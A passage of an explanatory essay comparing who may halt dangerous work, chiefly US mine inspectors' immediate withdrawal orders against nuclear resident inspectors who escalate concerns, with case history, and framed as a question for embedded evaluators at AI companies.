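# Should an inspector be able to stop dangerous work on the spot? Mine withdrawal orders, nuclear escalation and AI companies

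## Who can order dangerous work to stop

Stop-work power is the legal authority to make a company halt an activity at once, before any hearing. Two United States agencies assign it in nearly opposite ways. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger must immediately order people out of the affected area, without asking a supervisor or a judge. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspector stationed permanently at a reactor cannot order it to shut down. That inspector alerts the plant's staff and telephones a superior, and officials in a regional office or at headquarters decide whether to issue an order.

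A mine inspector can order dangerous work to stop on the spot, while a nuclear inspector has to escalate the concern. This seems backwards, because the nuclear inspector is at the plant most working days and a reactor accident can harm people far beyond the site, whereas the mine inspector is a visitor. Yet both arrangements have lasted for decades and have serious defenders. Anyone who wants to place outside assessors inside AI companies now faces the same choice.

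### The two agencies and their inspectors

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, inspects mines ranging from deep coal workings to gravel pits. Its inspectors check conditions such as ventilation, roof support, gas and machinery against federal standards and write citations for violations. The Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 (the Mine Act) requires them to inspect every underground mine in full at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. A full inspection of a large underground mine can take weeks, so inspectors are often at the biggest mines, while a small mine may go months without a visit.

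The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civil reactors, work it took over from the Atomic Energy Commission in January 1975. According to the eCFR's *Title 10*, the online text of the federal nuclear regulations, five commissioners head the agency, which has headquarters offices near Washington and four regional offices. The NRC also keeps resident inspectors at the plants. It says it started this programme in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island.

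The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), a chapter of the agency's inspection manual, sets the current staffing rules. A site with one or two reactors gets two resident inspectors, and a site with three reactors gets three. At least one of them, or a qualified stand-in, should be there every regular working day, with no gap longer than three working days in a row. Each site should also get at least 50 hours of inspection a year on nights and weekends, out of roughly 5,600 such hours, so resident inspectors are far from providing a round-the-clock watch. No resident may stay at one site for more than ten years without special approval.

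Each morning, according to NRC slides on the job, a resident inspector hears from the control room operators about the state of the plant, then attends the plant's planning meeting and reports to the regional office. Independence rules bar residents from socialising with plant employees. In March 2026 the commissioners voted for a leaner inspection programme that keeps the two residents at each plant. Together with changes from 2025 and others still proposed for security inspections, it cuts the hours of baseline inspection (the minimum that every plant receives) by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

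A resident inspector can do quite a lot about a hazard, short of giving an order. Under the manual, an inspector who sees an unsafe practice must make "every reasonable attempt" to prevent it and must alert the plant's staff immediately, even if the warning spoils a later enforcement case. Inspectors may not let a hazard continue in order to collect evidence. But the resident's conclusions are provisional. When inspectors present results to a plant's managers at the end of an inspection, they are supposed to make clear that more senior NRC staff may still change them.

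### Four places where the decision can sit

The most direct design gives the decision to the inspector. Under the Mine Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining*, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must determine how much of the mine it affects and issue a withdrawal order, which requires the operator to clear that area. An imminent danger is a condition that "could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm" before anyone can correct it.

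The United Kingdom gives a similar power to inspectors in ordinary workplaces. Under section 22 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, an inspector who believes that an activity carries a risk of serious personal injury may serve a prohibition notice, which bans the activity until the employer has dealt with the risk. An inspector who finds people on a roof with no edge protection can write the notice on the spot, and it can take effect immediately. The notice can also cover work that has yet to start. As with the American mine order, the inspector need not find that anyone has broken a rule. However, the British inspector can choose whether to serve a notice, whereas the American inspector must issue the order. Employers can appeal to an employment tribunal.

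In the nuclear design, a senior official decides whether to order dangerous work to stop. The NRC's *Organization and Functions, Office of Enforcement* (2023) allows that headquarters office to prepare and issue orders to a plant's owner. In an emergency at a plant, ultimate authority over the agency's response belongs to the Chairman, the commissioner the President picks to lead the agency. The recipient of an order can ordinarily challenge it before it takes effect. The agency can also make an order effective immediately, in which case it stays in force while the challenge proceeds (NRC, 2015). An NRC order can therefore be as abrupt as a mine inspector's, but the finding must first reach a senior official who signs the order.

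Most American workplaces outside mining fall under a third arrangement, in which a court decides. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 covers most private employers, and the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces it. If an OSHA inspector concludes that a hazard could kill or seriously injure someone before the ordinary process of citations and deadlines could remove it, the inspector must tell the workers and the employer about the danger and that he or she is recommending court action. The department can then ask a federal district court for an injunction. Until a judge grants one, the inspector can only try to persuade the employer to act. That is often enough, because a court order is unnecessary once the employer pulls the workers out or fixes the hazard. If the Secretary of Labor arbitrarily refuses to seek an injunction, a worker at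 risk can sue to compel the department to do so.

The Labor Department runs both OSHA and MSHA, but their inspectors have different powers. An MSHA inspector who finds an unstable wall of earth above workers in a quarry can order them out in writing. An OSHA inspector who finds the same wall above workers in a trench on a building site has to warn them and ask the department's lawyers to seek a court order. The physical danger doesn't seem to justify this difference. The two laws have separate legislative histories, and Congress gave mine inspectors a power it withheld from OSHA inspectors.

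The final option is to put the decision in a rule that binds the operator in advance, so that no official has to decide on the day. Every US reactor licence includes technical specifications, which state what equipment must be working and what the owner must do when it isn't. Under the NRC's standard version for one common reactor type, an owner who loses one of two emergency diesel generators has 72 hours to restore it. If the owner misses that deadline, the reactor must be shut down within the next six hours and fully cooled down within the next 36. The times allowed vary between licences.

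This reverses the senior official's usual role. Under the technical specifications the default is to stop, and an owner who wants to keep running outside them needs the agency to agree not to enforce them. NRC guidance allows the agency to do this by issuing a notice of enforcement discretion, which covers a requirement that would otherwise shut the plant. The agency expects staff to issue these notices infrequently. An owner may also depart from the specifications without prior approval in an emergency, when it must act immediately to protect the public.

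Much then depends on the owner's assessment of its own equipment. In November 2005, one plant's operator reported a problem with cooling system valves that might have disabled a safety function. An evaluation later found that the valves were operable, so the event no longer counted as reportable, according to the NRC (2005) event log. The operator notified the resident inspector, but this did not require the inspector to decide whether the reactor could run.

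Lawmakers can combine these designs, and the Mine Act contains three of them. The first is the inspector's own order. The second covers a danger that is not yet imminent but that existing technology cannot fix, when there is no reasonable assurance that continued mining will not make it imminent. The inspector then issues only a notice, and the Secretary of Labor investigates, offers a public hearing, and either cancels the notice or orders people out. The third lets the Secretary ask a federal court for an injunction when an operator defies an order, refuses entry to inspectors, or engages in a pattern of violations that amounts to a continuing hazard. Decisions appear to be made at a lower level when there is less time. That is sensible, and it makes the nuclear arrangement look less strange if the technical specifications really do catch the urgent cases.

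### Seeing the danger, ordering the halt, lifting it

Arguments about stop-work power often conflate three questions: who sees the danger, who may order work to stop, and who may let it resume. The designs above combine the answers in different ways.

| Design | Who sees the danger | Who orders the halt | Who lets work resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Act, imminent danger | Inspector | The same inspector | Any authorised MSHA inspector, or a review body or court that overturns the order |
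| UK prohibition notice | Inspector | The same inspector | The employer, once it has remedied the matters in the notice, unless a tribunal cancels the notice first |
| NRC order | Resident or visiting inspector, or the plant's own staff | Senior NRC official | Senior NRC official, or the agency after a hearing |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | Inspector | Federal judge | Federal judge; a restraining order made without notice to the employer lapses within five days |
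| Reactor technical specifications | Usually the plant's own staff | The operator, because its licence requires it | The operator, once it meets the licence conditions again |

A resident inspector is more likely to see a danger because they are on site, but that doesn't mean they should also decide what to do about it. The NRC's arrangement rests on separating the two roles. Under guidance the NRC (2026) issued in May, the inspector's daily walk through the control room is for keeping up with the plant and spotting unexpected conditions that call for further inspection. The inspector gathers this information for the agency, which makes its decisions elsewhere. A critic would answer that a problem seems less urgent as reports of it pass up the agency, and that an official who has not seen it will find it easier to wait.

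The power to lift a halt, shown in the right-hand column, deserves more attention than it gets. If any inspector can lift a halt the same afternoon, once the air is clear, the mine loses a shift. For dangers that technology cannot yet fix, the Mine Act has a slower route that requires a public hearing before the Secretary lets anyone back in. An operator can pressure an inspector who has the power to lift a halt alone. But if only a much more senior official can lift it, an inspector may hesitate to order a halt that he or she cannot easily end.

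### Three positions

One view is that the inspector on the spot should hold the power. Some dangers kill in minutes, and an inspector who can see the methane reading should not have to persuade someone who can't see it before stopping work. Mine law is the model for this view, and the British notice shows that a similar power can work across a whole economy.

Defenders of the nuclear arrangement want an inspector's finding to be escalated to officials who can weigh it against other evidence and answer for the result. They can point out that stopping a complex plant has its own risks, that one inspector may be wrong, and that licence rules can deal with emergencies that are too urgent to escalate.

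A more sceptical view is that the argument over who holds the power mostly misses the point, because enforcement seldom fails for lack of power to stop work. The main example is Upper Big Branch, a coal mine in West Virginia where an explosion killed 29 miners in April 2010. MSHA inspectors had every power described here and had been in the mine repeatedly. If that case is typical, reformers would do better to worry about what inspectors notice and whether they act on it than about which official signs the order.

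All three positions also apply to proposals for an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access inside an AI company, though how well they apply is debatable. Here, "AI inspector" means a person who inspects an AI company. Using an AI system as the inspector raises a separate question, covered near the end.

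## The case for on-the-spot power: the mine inspector's withdrawal order

Methane is the main reason mine inspectors hold this power. The gas escapes from coal as miners cut it, and nobody can see, smell or taste it. When it makes up between 5 and 15% of the air, a weak spark from a brake or an exposed electrical connection is enough to make it explode. An inspector who finds 6% methane in a pocket of the roof can't tell whether it will ignite within a minute or sit there harmlessly all week.

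The argument is largely about time. Senators reporting on a coal mine bill in 1969 wrote that delays of even a few minutes "may be critical or disastrous". The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent tribunal that hears challenges to MSHA's orders, quoted that passage in *Secretary of Labor v. Utah Power & Light Company* (1991) to explain the order's purpose. If the inspector needed approval, he would have to reach a telephone, describe the place to someone who had never seen it, answer questions and wait, while people kept working near the gas.

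Waiting for a superior would also improve the decision very little. A superior on the surface knows only what the inspector tells him. He can't see how far the nearest ventilation curtain is from the gas, or whether someone has parked a machine around the corner. He might be calmer and have experience of other mines, which would help if the decision could wait until the afternoon.

If an inspector evacuates part of a mine unnecessarily, the operator loses some production and can contest the order afterwards, but if the inspector wrongly waits, everyone in that part of the mine could die. Stopping is also fairly safe, because people walk out and the power goes off, which removes the most likely sources of sparks. The argument depends heavily on stopping being safe, and it would be weaker for a plant that is dangerous to shut down.

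The fire at the Sunshine silver mine in Idaho in May 1972 shows what can happen when people underground wait for someone senior. According to the House Committee on Education and Labor's *Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977* (1977), a report on that year's bill, miners noticed smoke at about 11:40 a.m. The company's principal operating officials were 45 miles away at the annual shareholders' meeting, and nobody on site was in charge of the whole mine. Staff went looking for the fire before they evacuated, and 91 miners died of carbon monoxide poisoning. The fire is only an analogy for the inspector's position and can't prove much about it, because the chain of command that failed was the company's, not a government agency's, and poor training and a bad ventilation layout made things worse.

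Another reason to keep the decision away from headquarters is that senior officials may have other goals. Until 1977 the Interior Department both promoted mineral production and enforced mine safety. The Senate Committee on Human Resources' *Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977* (1977), its report on the same reform, described a basic conflict between the two jobs, since enforcing the law means interrupting production. An order that an inspector can issue alone doesn't need approval from officials who also care about output.

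### From a right of entry to a power to close

Congress let federal inspectors enter coal mines eleven years before it let them close one, and it usually acted only after many miners had died. When it created the Bureau of Mines in 1910, it expressly denied the bureau's employees any authority to inspect or supervise mines. For the next three decades, federal investigators needed the owner's permission to go underground and had no authority to publicise what they saw.

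Four methane explosions killed 257 coal miners in 1940. Congress responded in 1941 by giving inspectors the right to enter mines and letting the Bureau of Mines publish their findings. Forbes (1954), then the bureau's director, noted in the article *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act* that the 1941 law gave inspectors no power to require compliance with their recommendations. An operator could therefore keep mining after an inspector reported explosive gas.

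The federal government ran many of the country's coal mines in 1946 and 1947, and it agreed a safety code with the mineworkers' union. The code became voluntary once the owners had their mines back. Congress then asked operators and states to report how far the mines were following the bureau's recommendations, and they reported 33% compliance.

In December 1951 an explosion at West Frankfort, Illinois, killed 119 miners. The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act followed in 1952 and gave inspectors the power to issue withdrawal orders for imminent danger. According to MSHA's *Legislative History of U.S. Mine Safety and Health*, the Act exempted surface mines and any mine with fewer than 15 employees, and it set fines only for defying a withdrawal order or keeping inspectors out, not for breaking safety standards. Congress aimed the Act at major disasters and left accidents that killed one or two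 miners at a time, about 90% of the total, to state law and the voluntary code.

That split between binding rules and a voluntary code produced a rough natural experiment. In the House Committee on Education and Labor's *Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act* (1969), John O'Leary, then head of the Bureau of Mines, testified that the bureau got virtually 100% compliance with the mandatory provisions. He said compliance with the voluntary code averaged about 65% at large mines, and at small mines it was 33% in one state and 7% in another. The Secretary of the Interior, Walter Hickel, told the same committee that the death rate from major disasters had fallen by about half since 1952, while the overall death rate had not improved since 1947. Both men were asking Congress for more power, so they had reason to pick flattering comparisons, though that probably doesn't explain the whole gap in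 compliance. Their figures also reflect the whole package of binding rules, and the inspector's order was only one part of it.

Two laws in 1966 extended federal safety rules to small coal mines and let inspectors order closures in metal and other non-coal mines. In November 1968 an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners, and about a year later Congress passed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969. The act required four inspections a year of every underground coal mine and made fines mandatory. It also extended the imminent danger order to any condition likely to kill or seriously injure someone, even if no disaster threatened.

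The Sunshine fire and the Scotia explosions led to the last major revision of the law, the Mine Act of 1977. Two methane explosions at Scotia, a Kentucky coal mine, killed 23 miners and three federal inspectors in March 1976. Inspectors there had been able to order people out for years, and had recorded 62 ventilation violations since January 1974. The Senate committee concluded that the law had no way to deal with operators who fix each violation and then commit it again. The 1977 act added the pattern of violations power for such cases, which also figures in the Upper Big Branch case. It also put all mines under one statute and moved enforcement to the Labor Department.

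Accident statistics from this period don't clearly show how much the on-the-spot order achieved. By the Senate committee's figures, the death rate in coal mines fell from 1.05 per million hours worked in 1970 to 0.40 in 1976. In other mines it fell only from 0.43 to 0.33, though inspectors could close both kinds of mine for imminent danger throughout those years. The committee attributed the difference to fines, which only the coal law imposed. Coal mines also got far more inspections. If closure orders had caused most of the decline, the two rates should have fallen by more similar amounts. The case for the order therefore has to rest more on how quickly the danger develops than on accident statistics.

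### Section 107(a), step by step

The modern power is in section 107(a) of the Mine Act, and an inspector can use it after finding an imminent danger. A danger is imminent if the harm could come before anyone can correct the condition, so the inspector has to compare how soon the harm might come with how long the repair would take. A cracked handrail that a fitter will replace in ten minutes may not qualify, but the same crack above a busy walkway, with no spare rail in the mine, might.

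An inspector can order a withdrawal without finding a broken rule, and the Commission noted in the Utah Power & Light case that he can do so even if the operator did not create the danger. The inspector in that case ordered two 20-ton diesel scoops out of a Utah mine because their drivers had large blind spots, and he alleged no violation. The Commission did not object to the lack of a violation, but it overturned the order because it thought a collision was possible at some point, not impending.

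In 1977 the Senate committee rejected any test of imminent danger based on the percentage chance of an accident, and asked inspectors and the Commission to construe the withdrawal power "expansively". The Commission later adopted a narrower test, which requires that the danger have a reasonable potential to cause death or serious injury within a short period of time. It worried that a looser test would make every serious hazard count as an emergency. Even under the narrower test, an inspector doesn't have to show that an accident is more likely than not.

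The duty to issue the order (the statute's word is "shall") protects the inspector as well as the miners, because a mine manager has little to gain from pleading for another hour if the inspector can't lawfully grant it. The protection is incomplete because whether a danger is imminent is still, according to MSHA's policy manual, "a judgment to be made in light of all relevant circumstances". An inspector who wants to avoid a fight can decide that the danger isn't imminent.

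The judgement must be the inspector's own. MSHA once directed an inspector to issue an imminent danger order whenever methane passed 4.5% at certain measuring points in a Cumberland Coal mine. The Commission threw out the resulting orders in 2006, in part because the directive had left the inspector nothing to decide.

The area that the order clears may be a single passage or the entire mine. The Act lets a few people stay or go in, and the U.S. Code's *Citations and orders* lists them:

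- people the operator needs there to correct the condition
- public officials whose duties take them into the area
- a representative of the miners who is qualified to examine the mine, or who goes in with someone who is
- consultants to any of these people

An inspector can give the order orally and write it up afterwards. The written version must describe the danger in detail and identify the area, and the inspector must sign it. The Senate committee said the description is there to tell the operator what to fix, and it asked that no one invalidate an order over a gap in the wording.

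The order lasts until an inspector determines that the danger and the conditions or practices that caused it are gone. The requirement to remove the causes was added in 1977. Under the 1969 Act, an inspector could lift an order as soon as the danger itself had passed. Now, if gas has built up because a curtain hangs in the wrong place, someone has to move the curtain as well as air out the passage.

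An operator who disagrees has 30 days to apply to the Commission. The miners' representative can also apply, for instance to argue that an inspector lifted an order too early. Meanwhile, under the U.S. Code, neither the Commission nor a court may grant temporary relief from the order, so the operator has to clear the area before arguing against it. The House's 1969 bill would have let the Secretary suspend an order during review. It also guaranteed miners sent home by a closure order full pay for the rest of the shift, and up to four hours' pay for the next one if the mine was still shut. The current Act keeps a similar guarantee, so miners have less reason to resent the inspector who orders them out.

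Most of these orders deal with hazards other than explosions. In *Imminent Danger*, Eiter, Hrica and Willmer (2018), of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, counted 1,821 orders at metal and non-metal mines between 2010 and 2016. They read 797 orders from 2013 to 2015 and judged that in 65% of them a worker had skipped a single safety procedure. In one case, an inspector saw a delivery driver walking near the edge of a shipping container, more than ten feet up, without fall protection. Stopping the work meant telling one person to come down. Calling a regional office first would be absurd in a case like this, and is a realistic option only when the order is expensive.

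### The other orders an inspector can issue

Section 107(a) of the Mine Act is the emergency power, but the Act also lets an inspector order people out in several situations where nobody is in immediate danger.

| Section | What the inspector must find | Who has to leave | What ends the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 107(a), imminent danger | A danger likely to kill or seriously injure before anyone can correct it; no violation needed | Everyone in the danger area, apart from those allowed in to deal with it | An inspector finds that the danger and its cause have gone |
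| 104(b), failure to correct | The operator has missed the deadline for fixing a cited violation, and deserves no extension | Everyone in the area the violation affects, with the same exceptions | An inspector finds that the operator has fixed the violation |
| 104(d), unwarrantable failure | A second violation through "unwarrantable failure" within 90 days of a citation for the first | Everyone in the area the violation affects, with the same exceptions | An inspector finds the violation fixed, but similar violations bring new orders until an inspection finds none |
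| 104(g), untrained miner | A miner lacks the safety training that the law requires | That miner, from the whole mine | An inspector finds that the miner has had the training |
| 103(k), accident | An accident has happened | Whoever the inspector thinks should leave; the order can also control other work | MSHA lifts or changes the order as the operator makes the area safe |

"Unwarrantable failure" means something worse than ordinary carelessness, such as leaving a hazard unfixed after the mine's own staff have reported it. MSHA's *Mine Safety and Health Deskbook*, which reprints the Act, defines "accident" broadly to include any explosion, ignition, fire or flooding, as well as any injury or death.

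The orders differ in purpose, and an inspector can combine them. In January 1989 an inspector at a West Virginia coal facility found that someone had removed the guard from a conveyor roller and that miners had been cleaning around it with the belt running. At 8:21 a.m. he issued two orders, one for imminent danger and one for unwarrantable failure, and the company had the guard back on by 8:45. The company argued that he could use only one withdrawal order for one hazard. Ezel's *Eastern Associated Coal Corporation*, a legal research service's copy of the Commission's 1991 decision, explains that the company lost because the imminent danger order got people away from the roller, while the unwarrantable failure order kept up the pressure on an operator that had let the same thing happen before.

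The accident power is the most flexible. In 2015 a federal appeals court called section 107(a) "an emergency blunderbuss, unsubtle and extreme", and contrasted it with section 103(k), which lets an inspector set whatever restrictions fit the case. Section 103(k) doesn't require proof that another accident is about to happen. After a small fire, for example, the inspector might allow repairs but forbid coal cutting until the company has tested the air.

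### The methane level at which the operator must act alone

Congress also required mine operators to act on methane without waiting for an inspector. Chairman Mary Lu Jordan and Commissioner Robert Cohen described the rule in their opinion in *Secretary of Labor v. Jim Walter Resources, Inc*, a September 2015 Commission decision. A qualified person must test the air at each working place at the start of every shift, and at least every 20 minutes while electrical equipment is running. At 1% methane, the operator must immediately cut the power to the equipment at the coal face and improve the ventilation. At 1.5%, it must withdraw everyone from the endangered area except people needed for the repair, and cut off all electric power there. Work can resume when the reading falls below 1%.

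The trigger is less than a third of the explosive level because methane can build up quickly once it reaches 1.5%, and because a modest reading in the air leaving a section can mean there is a much richer pocket upstream.

The rule that a mine operator must withdraw people when methane reaches 1.5% is the mining counterpart of a reactor's technical specifications. Ezel's *Wyoming Fuel Company*, a copy of another 1991 decision, shows how the Commission keeps this duty separate from the inspector's order. A foreman at a Colorado mine had found methane above 1.5%, withdrawn everyone and posted the entrance to keep them out. An inspector then arrived, measured 1.7%, and issued an imminent danger order because he believed the rule required him to. The Commission cancelled the order because the gas was well short of explosive, the miners had already left, and the rule applies to the operator. If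 an operator fails to withdraw people at 1.5%, the inspector should cite it for the violation, and can order people out if it still doesn't act.

The inspector's order covers cases that the operator's own duty to clear the area at 1.5% can miss, because that duty works only if someone takes a reading in the right place. The scheduled tests concentrate on the working face and the air leaving it, but gas can collect elsewhere or between tests. It can also collect at a mine where the person holding the meter would rather not find it.

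### A roof cavity in Alabama

On 13 August 2012, MSHA inspector Larry McDonald was at Jim Walter Resources' No. 7 mine in Brookwood, Alabama, to check the rock dust, which operators spread to stop coal dust from exploding. The mine gave off about 20 million cubic feet of methane a day. The trial judge's decision, *Jim Walter Resources, Inc* (Gilbert, 2014), describes the inspection. The company's safety supervisor, John Connellan, and a union representative, Steve Pendley, were with McDonald.

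They came through a door into a long crosscut, a passage that connects two parallel tunnels, and the reading on McDonald's methane detector rose by 0.4 of a percentage point. About 25 feet beyond a curtain hung to steer fresh air through the passage, he saw a hole in the roof, roughly seven feet long, five feet wide and two feet deep. He climbed onto a pallet of blocks and raised the detector into it. Two inches above the roofline it read 1%. As he lifted it further, the reading passed 5% and then went off the scale, with more than a foot of cavity still above the detector.

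He asked the others to check. By McDonald's account, both of their detectors confirmed the reading before he did anything else. Connellan remembered taking his own reading a little later, after he had gone to have the power cut. Either way, the company's supervisor and the miners' representative each saw the result on their own instrument, so they had no grounds to dispute the gas reading.

At 11:00 McDonald told Connellan that he was issuing an imminent danger order. Connellan sent a miner to fetch more curtain and walked to the section's power centre, where the shift supervisor switched off the electricity. On McDonald's advice he also hit the emergency stop on the conveyor belt. Only the people needed to improve the ventilation could stay. They extended the curtain by about 25 feet so that air blew into the cavity, and the gas cleared within seconds. McDonald climbed back onto the blocks,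 got no alarm and ended the order. The job had taken less than 20 minutes. He also wrote a citation for the gas accumulation and took a bottle sample that a laboratory later measured at 51.77% methane.

Air containing 52% methane is too rich to explode. But the concentration fell to 1% at the edge of the hole, so somewhere in between was a layer in the explosive range, and diluting the pocket would bring all of it through that range. That is a good reason to cut the power before moving the curtain.

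The company contested the order, and the decisive question was what could have lit the gas. McDonald named four possible sources. Judge Gilbert dismissed three (a cable, a battery charger and the power centre) because they were downwind and too far away. The fourth was a Lo Trac, a small supply hauler without explosion-proof casings. McDonald said he had seen it in the crosscut that morning. The miner who drove it said it had never gone in, and by the time of the order it was at least 200 feet from the cavity, with a danger tag on it because of a minor oil leak. Gilbert still upheld the order because the machine worked, it usually carried supplies to that crosscut, and McDonald could reasonably expect it to return.

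The Commission agreed by three votes to two. Nakamura followed the judge's reasoning. Jordan and Cohen would have gone further, holding that an explosive level of methane in any place where miners work or travel justifies the order, without any need to identify a possible spark. Commissioners Michael Young and William Althen dissented. They wrote that the gas could have exploded only if, within 20 minutes, someone had put the Lo Trac back into service and driven it up the crosscut past the people moving the curtain, and it had then thrown a spark several feet up into the hole. They also pointed out that McDonald had slowed the repair by insisting that the power go off and the miners leave first.

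The dissenters are probably right that the risk that morning was small. The operator might well have cleared the area and fixed the curtain just as fast if McDonald had only shown Connellan the reading. But the dissenters rely on facts McDonald learned after he gave the order. When he gave it, his detector was off the scale, he didn't know how much gas was above it, and he couldn't be sure that one curtain would clear it. Nakamura replied that the law judges an inspector on what he knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time.

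None of the five commissioners suggested that McDonald should have consulted a superior. The two dissenters thought he should have taken more time to look around before deciding, but they accepted that his decision could be almost instantaneous if miners were working near the gas. The commissioners ruled on such a case the same day. Eighteen months before McDonald's decision, another inspector had found methane at the same mine, close to where miners were cutting coal. In *Jim Walter Resources, Inc*, Young, Nakamura and Althen give the reading as 5.6%, again in a roof cavity. All five commissioners voted to uphold that inspector's order.

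## The case for sending the decision upward: the resident inspector at a nuclear plant

Stopping was the easy part at the Alabama mine, where most people could walk away. A reactor is much harder to make safe by stopping it. Inserting the control rods ends the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel goes on producing heat from radioactive decay, at about 6% of full power at first and still close to half a percent a day later. In a large reactor, that is enough to boil away roughly 20 tonnes of water an hour. Someone has to stay and keep the fuel cool, so ordering everyone out would not make the plant safe.

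Stopping a reactor therefore takes further work. Operators bring the power down over several hours, switch the plant's own electricity supply from its generator to the outside grid, and start the pumps that cool the core once the steam system no longer can. Any of these steps can go wrong, and that is more likely if the reactor is being stopped because of a fault in equipment that the shutdown needs. Somebody then has to compare the risk of running for another day with a faulty pump against the risk of shutting down without it. That takes calculation that an inspector usually can't do alone on the spot.

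This argument is weaker when the plant is healthy. American reactors together trip, or shut down suddenly, dozens of times a year, and the NRC manual treats an uncomplicated trip as a routine event of low significance. A mistaken order at a healthy plant would mostly cost the owner money. The risk of a shutdown matters more at a plant already in trouble, which is also where an inspector would most want to step in.

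An inspector's power to halt the reactor would have added nothing at Three Mile Island. On 28 March 1979 the pumps feeding water to the plant's steam generators stopped, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds, sooner than any inspector could have stopped it. But a relief valve had stuck open and cooling water was escaping through it. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. They needed someone to notice the open valve.

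The operator at a nuclear plant's controls does have on-the-spot power, and can trip the reactor by hand without asking anyone. The NRC licenses each operator individually. Under its *Organization and Functions, Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2025), a directive on who may decide what, the head of that office can suspend or revoke an operator's licence as well as a plant's. So the person best trained to stop the reactor already has the power to do it, and answers personally to the government for how he or she uses it. The obvious objection is that the operator also works for a company that loses money whenever the reactor is off.

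### How inspectors came to work at the plants

Federal reactor inspectors used to work from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a review by GAO, Congress's auditors. They had to trust much of the information in the owners' records. In a trial from June 1974 to late 1976, their agency had two inspectors move close to the plants and cover four sites between them.

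Greher, Thompson and Slider (1980), in *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program*, described what happened next. The trial inspectors spent more time on site and knew their plants better, with no clear sign that they had lost their objectivity. The NRC then compared four options:

- an inspector based near a cluster of sites, as in the trial
- at least one inspector working full time at each site
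- inspection around the clock at sites with reactors starting up or running
- around-the-clock monitoring of the control room, on top of a full-time inspector

The agency chose to station a full-time inspector at each site, a plan that would more than double inspectors' time there for about 30% more money. It judged that round-the-clock coverage would cost much more without making inspectors correspondingly more useful. GAO called the criteria in the 1977 study "very subjective", so the comparison is weak evidence. President Carter asked for resident inspectors in April 1977, the commissioners approved the plan in June, and the first 20 sites got them in 1978.

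The accident at Three Mile Island led the commissioners to decide in July 1979 that most sites should have at least two residents, with the additional inspectors concentrating on watching the work directly. At the end of September the agency had 40 residents in place, nine short of its goal, partly because it had diverted staff to the accident. By 1981 every operating plant had residents, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

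The expansion gave the NRC more inspectors but gave them no new power. Greher and colleagues stressed that the owner remained responsible for running the plant safely and that the NRC's job was to check that it did. In 1979 the agency hadn't decided how far a resident should go in an accident. GAO asked officials what a resident should do on seeing a safety valve open that should be closed, a question presumably prompted by Three Mile Island. Some thought the resident should only observe, and others wanted the resident to do more. Residents must now warn plant staff of any unsafe practice, though this duty doesn't extend to giving orders.

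Nobody GAO interviewed thought a resident should ever take control of a plant, mainly because residents had less training than operators. A new reactor operator's course could last 14 to 17 months, including two or three months on a simulator, while residents got seven days on one. The gap has presumably narrowed. According to a 2022 NRC background page, residents now have to pass an examination before a qualification board and take refresher training on their own type of reactor every three years. But they still lack the operators' daily experience of running a plant.

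### The proposal for an inspector in every control room

In January 1980 the White House budget office asked the NRC how it would keep vital plant operations under full-time watch, and what the alternatives were for a continuous federal presence in the control room. The NRC chairman's reply that June (NRC, 1980) is probably the fullest official statement of why the agency does not want a federal observer stationed continuously in the control room.

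Several of the reasons were practical. Covering every shift would take many inspectors, five or six for each plant by GAO's estimate. Inspectors confined to the control room could not check whether safety systems worked or watch maintenance and testing elsewhere in the plant. The job would be hard to recruit for because it would involve long stretches with little to do. To follow what the operators were doing, a control-room inspector would need training and experience equal to a senior reactor operator's, as well as knowledge of the NRC's rules.

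The chairman also objected that, in a situation that called for prompt action, operators might be tempted to consult the inspector, or to defer to the inspector on decisions that belonged to the plant's management. Even a silent inspector could slow them down. This is hardly a concern in a mine, where the right response to explosive gas is to leave and everyone knows how. At a reactor the right response may be one of a dozen valve movements, and an operator who looks to the inspector for approval loses time.

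This is the most interesting part of the NRC's case, but the letter offered it as a possibility and gave no evidence. It is also partly an argument against having residents on site at all, yet they already visit the control room daily, and GAO expected a resident to be there during an accident. The deference argument is stronger against letting residents issue orders. Operators can ignore an observer more easily than an official who might overrule them at any moment, and a resident who could issue orders would share the blame for not doing so.

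The chairman set out three other ways to staff the control room. The NRC could certify some of the owner's employees as inspectors, like the aircraft mechanics who are paid by airlines but answer to the Federal Aviation Administration for their inspections and can't be fired over them. It could also hire a contractor or ask an industry body such as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. He doubted that any of these would reassure the public.

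The NRC preferred to bring the plant's readings to its senior officials. It had already installed dedicated telephone lines between the control rooms and its headquarters, and it hoped to have a computer link running in 1982 that would display selected measurements from a plant in trouble. One commissioner, Victor Gilinsky, thought that date was premature. A strong argument for the mine inspector's power is that a superior on the surface knows only what the inspector tells him. That argument is weaker at a nuclear plant, because a reactor's pressure and temperature can appear on a screen hundreds of miles away, in front of several specialists at once, whereas methane in a roof cavity shows up on the detector in the inspector's hand. Remote readings help during an accident in progress, but they would not have shown the sleeping operators at Peach Bottom or the corrosion at Davis-Besse, two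 cases discussed later.

### What one resident can see, and do

A resident sees only a small part of a plant. According to the NRC's manual, inspections cover small samples of what an owner does in any area, and inspectors choose those samples for their importance to risk. Residents also can't be experts in everything. A House committee doubted that any one person could know enough to oversee a whole nuclear plant, and Greher and colleagues agreed, so specialists from the regional office support the residents.

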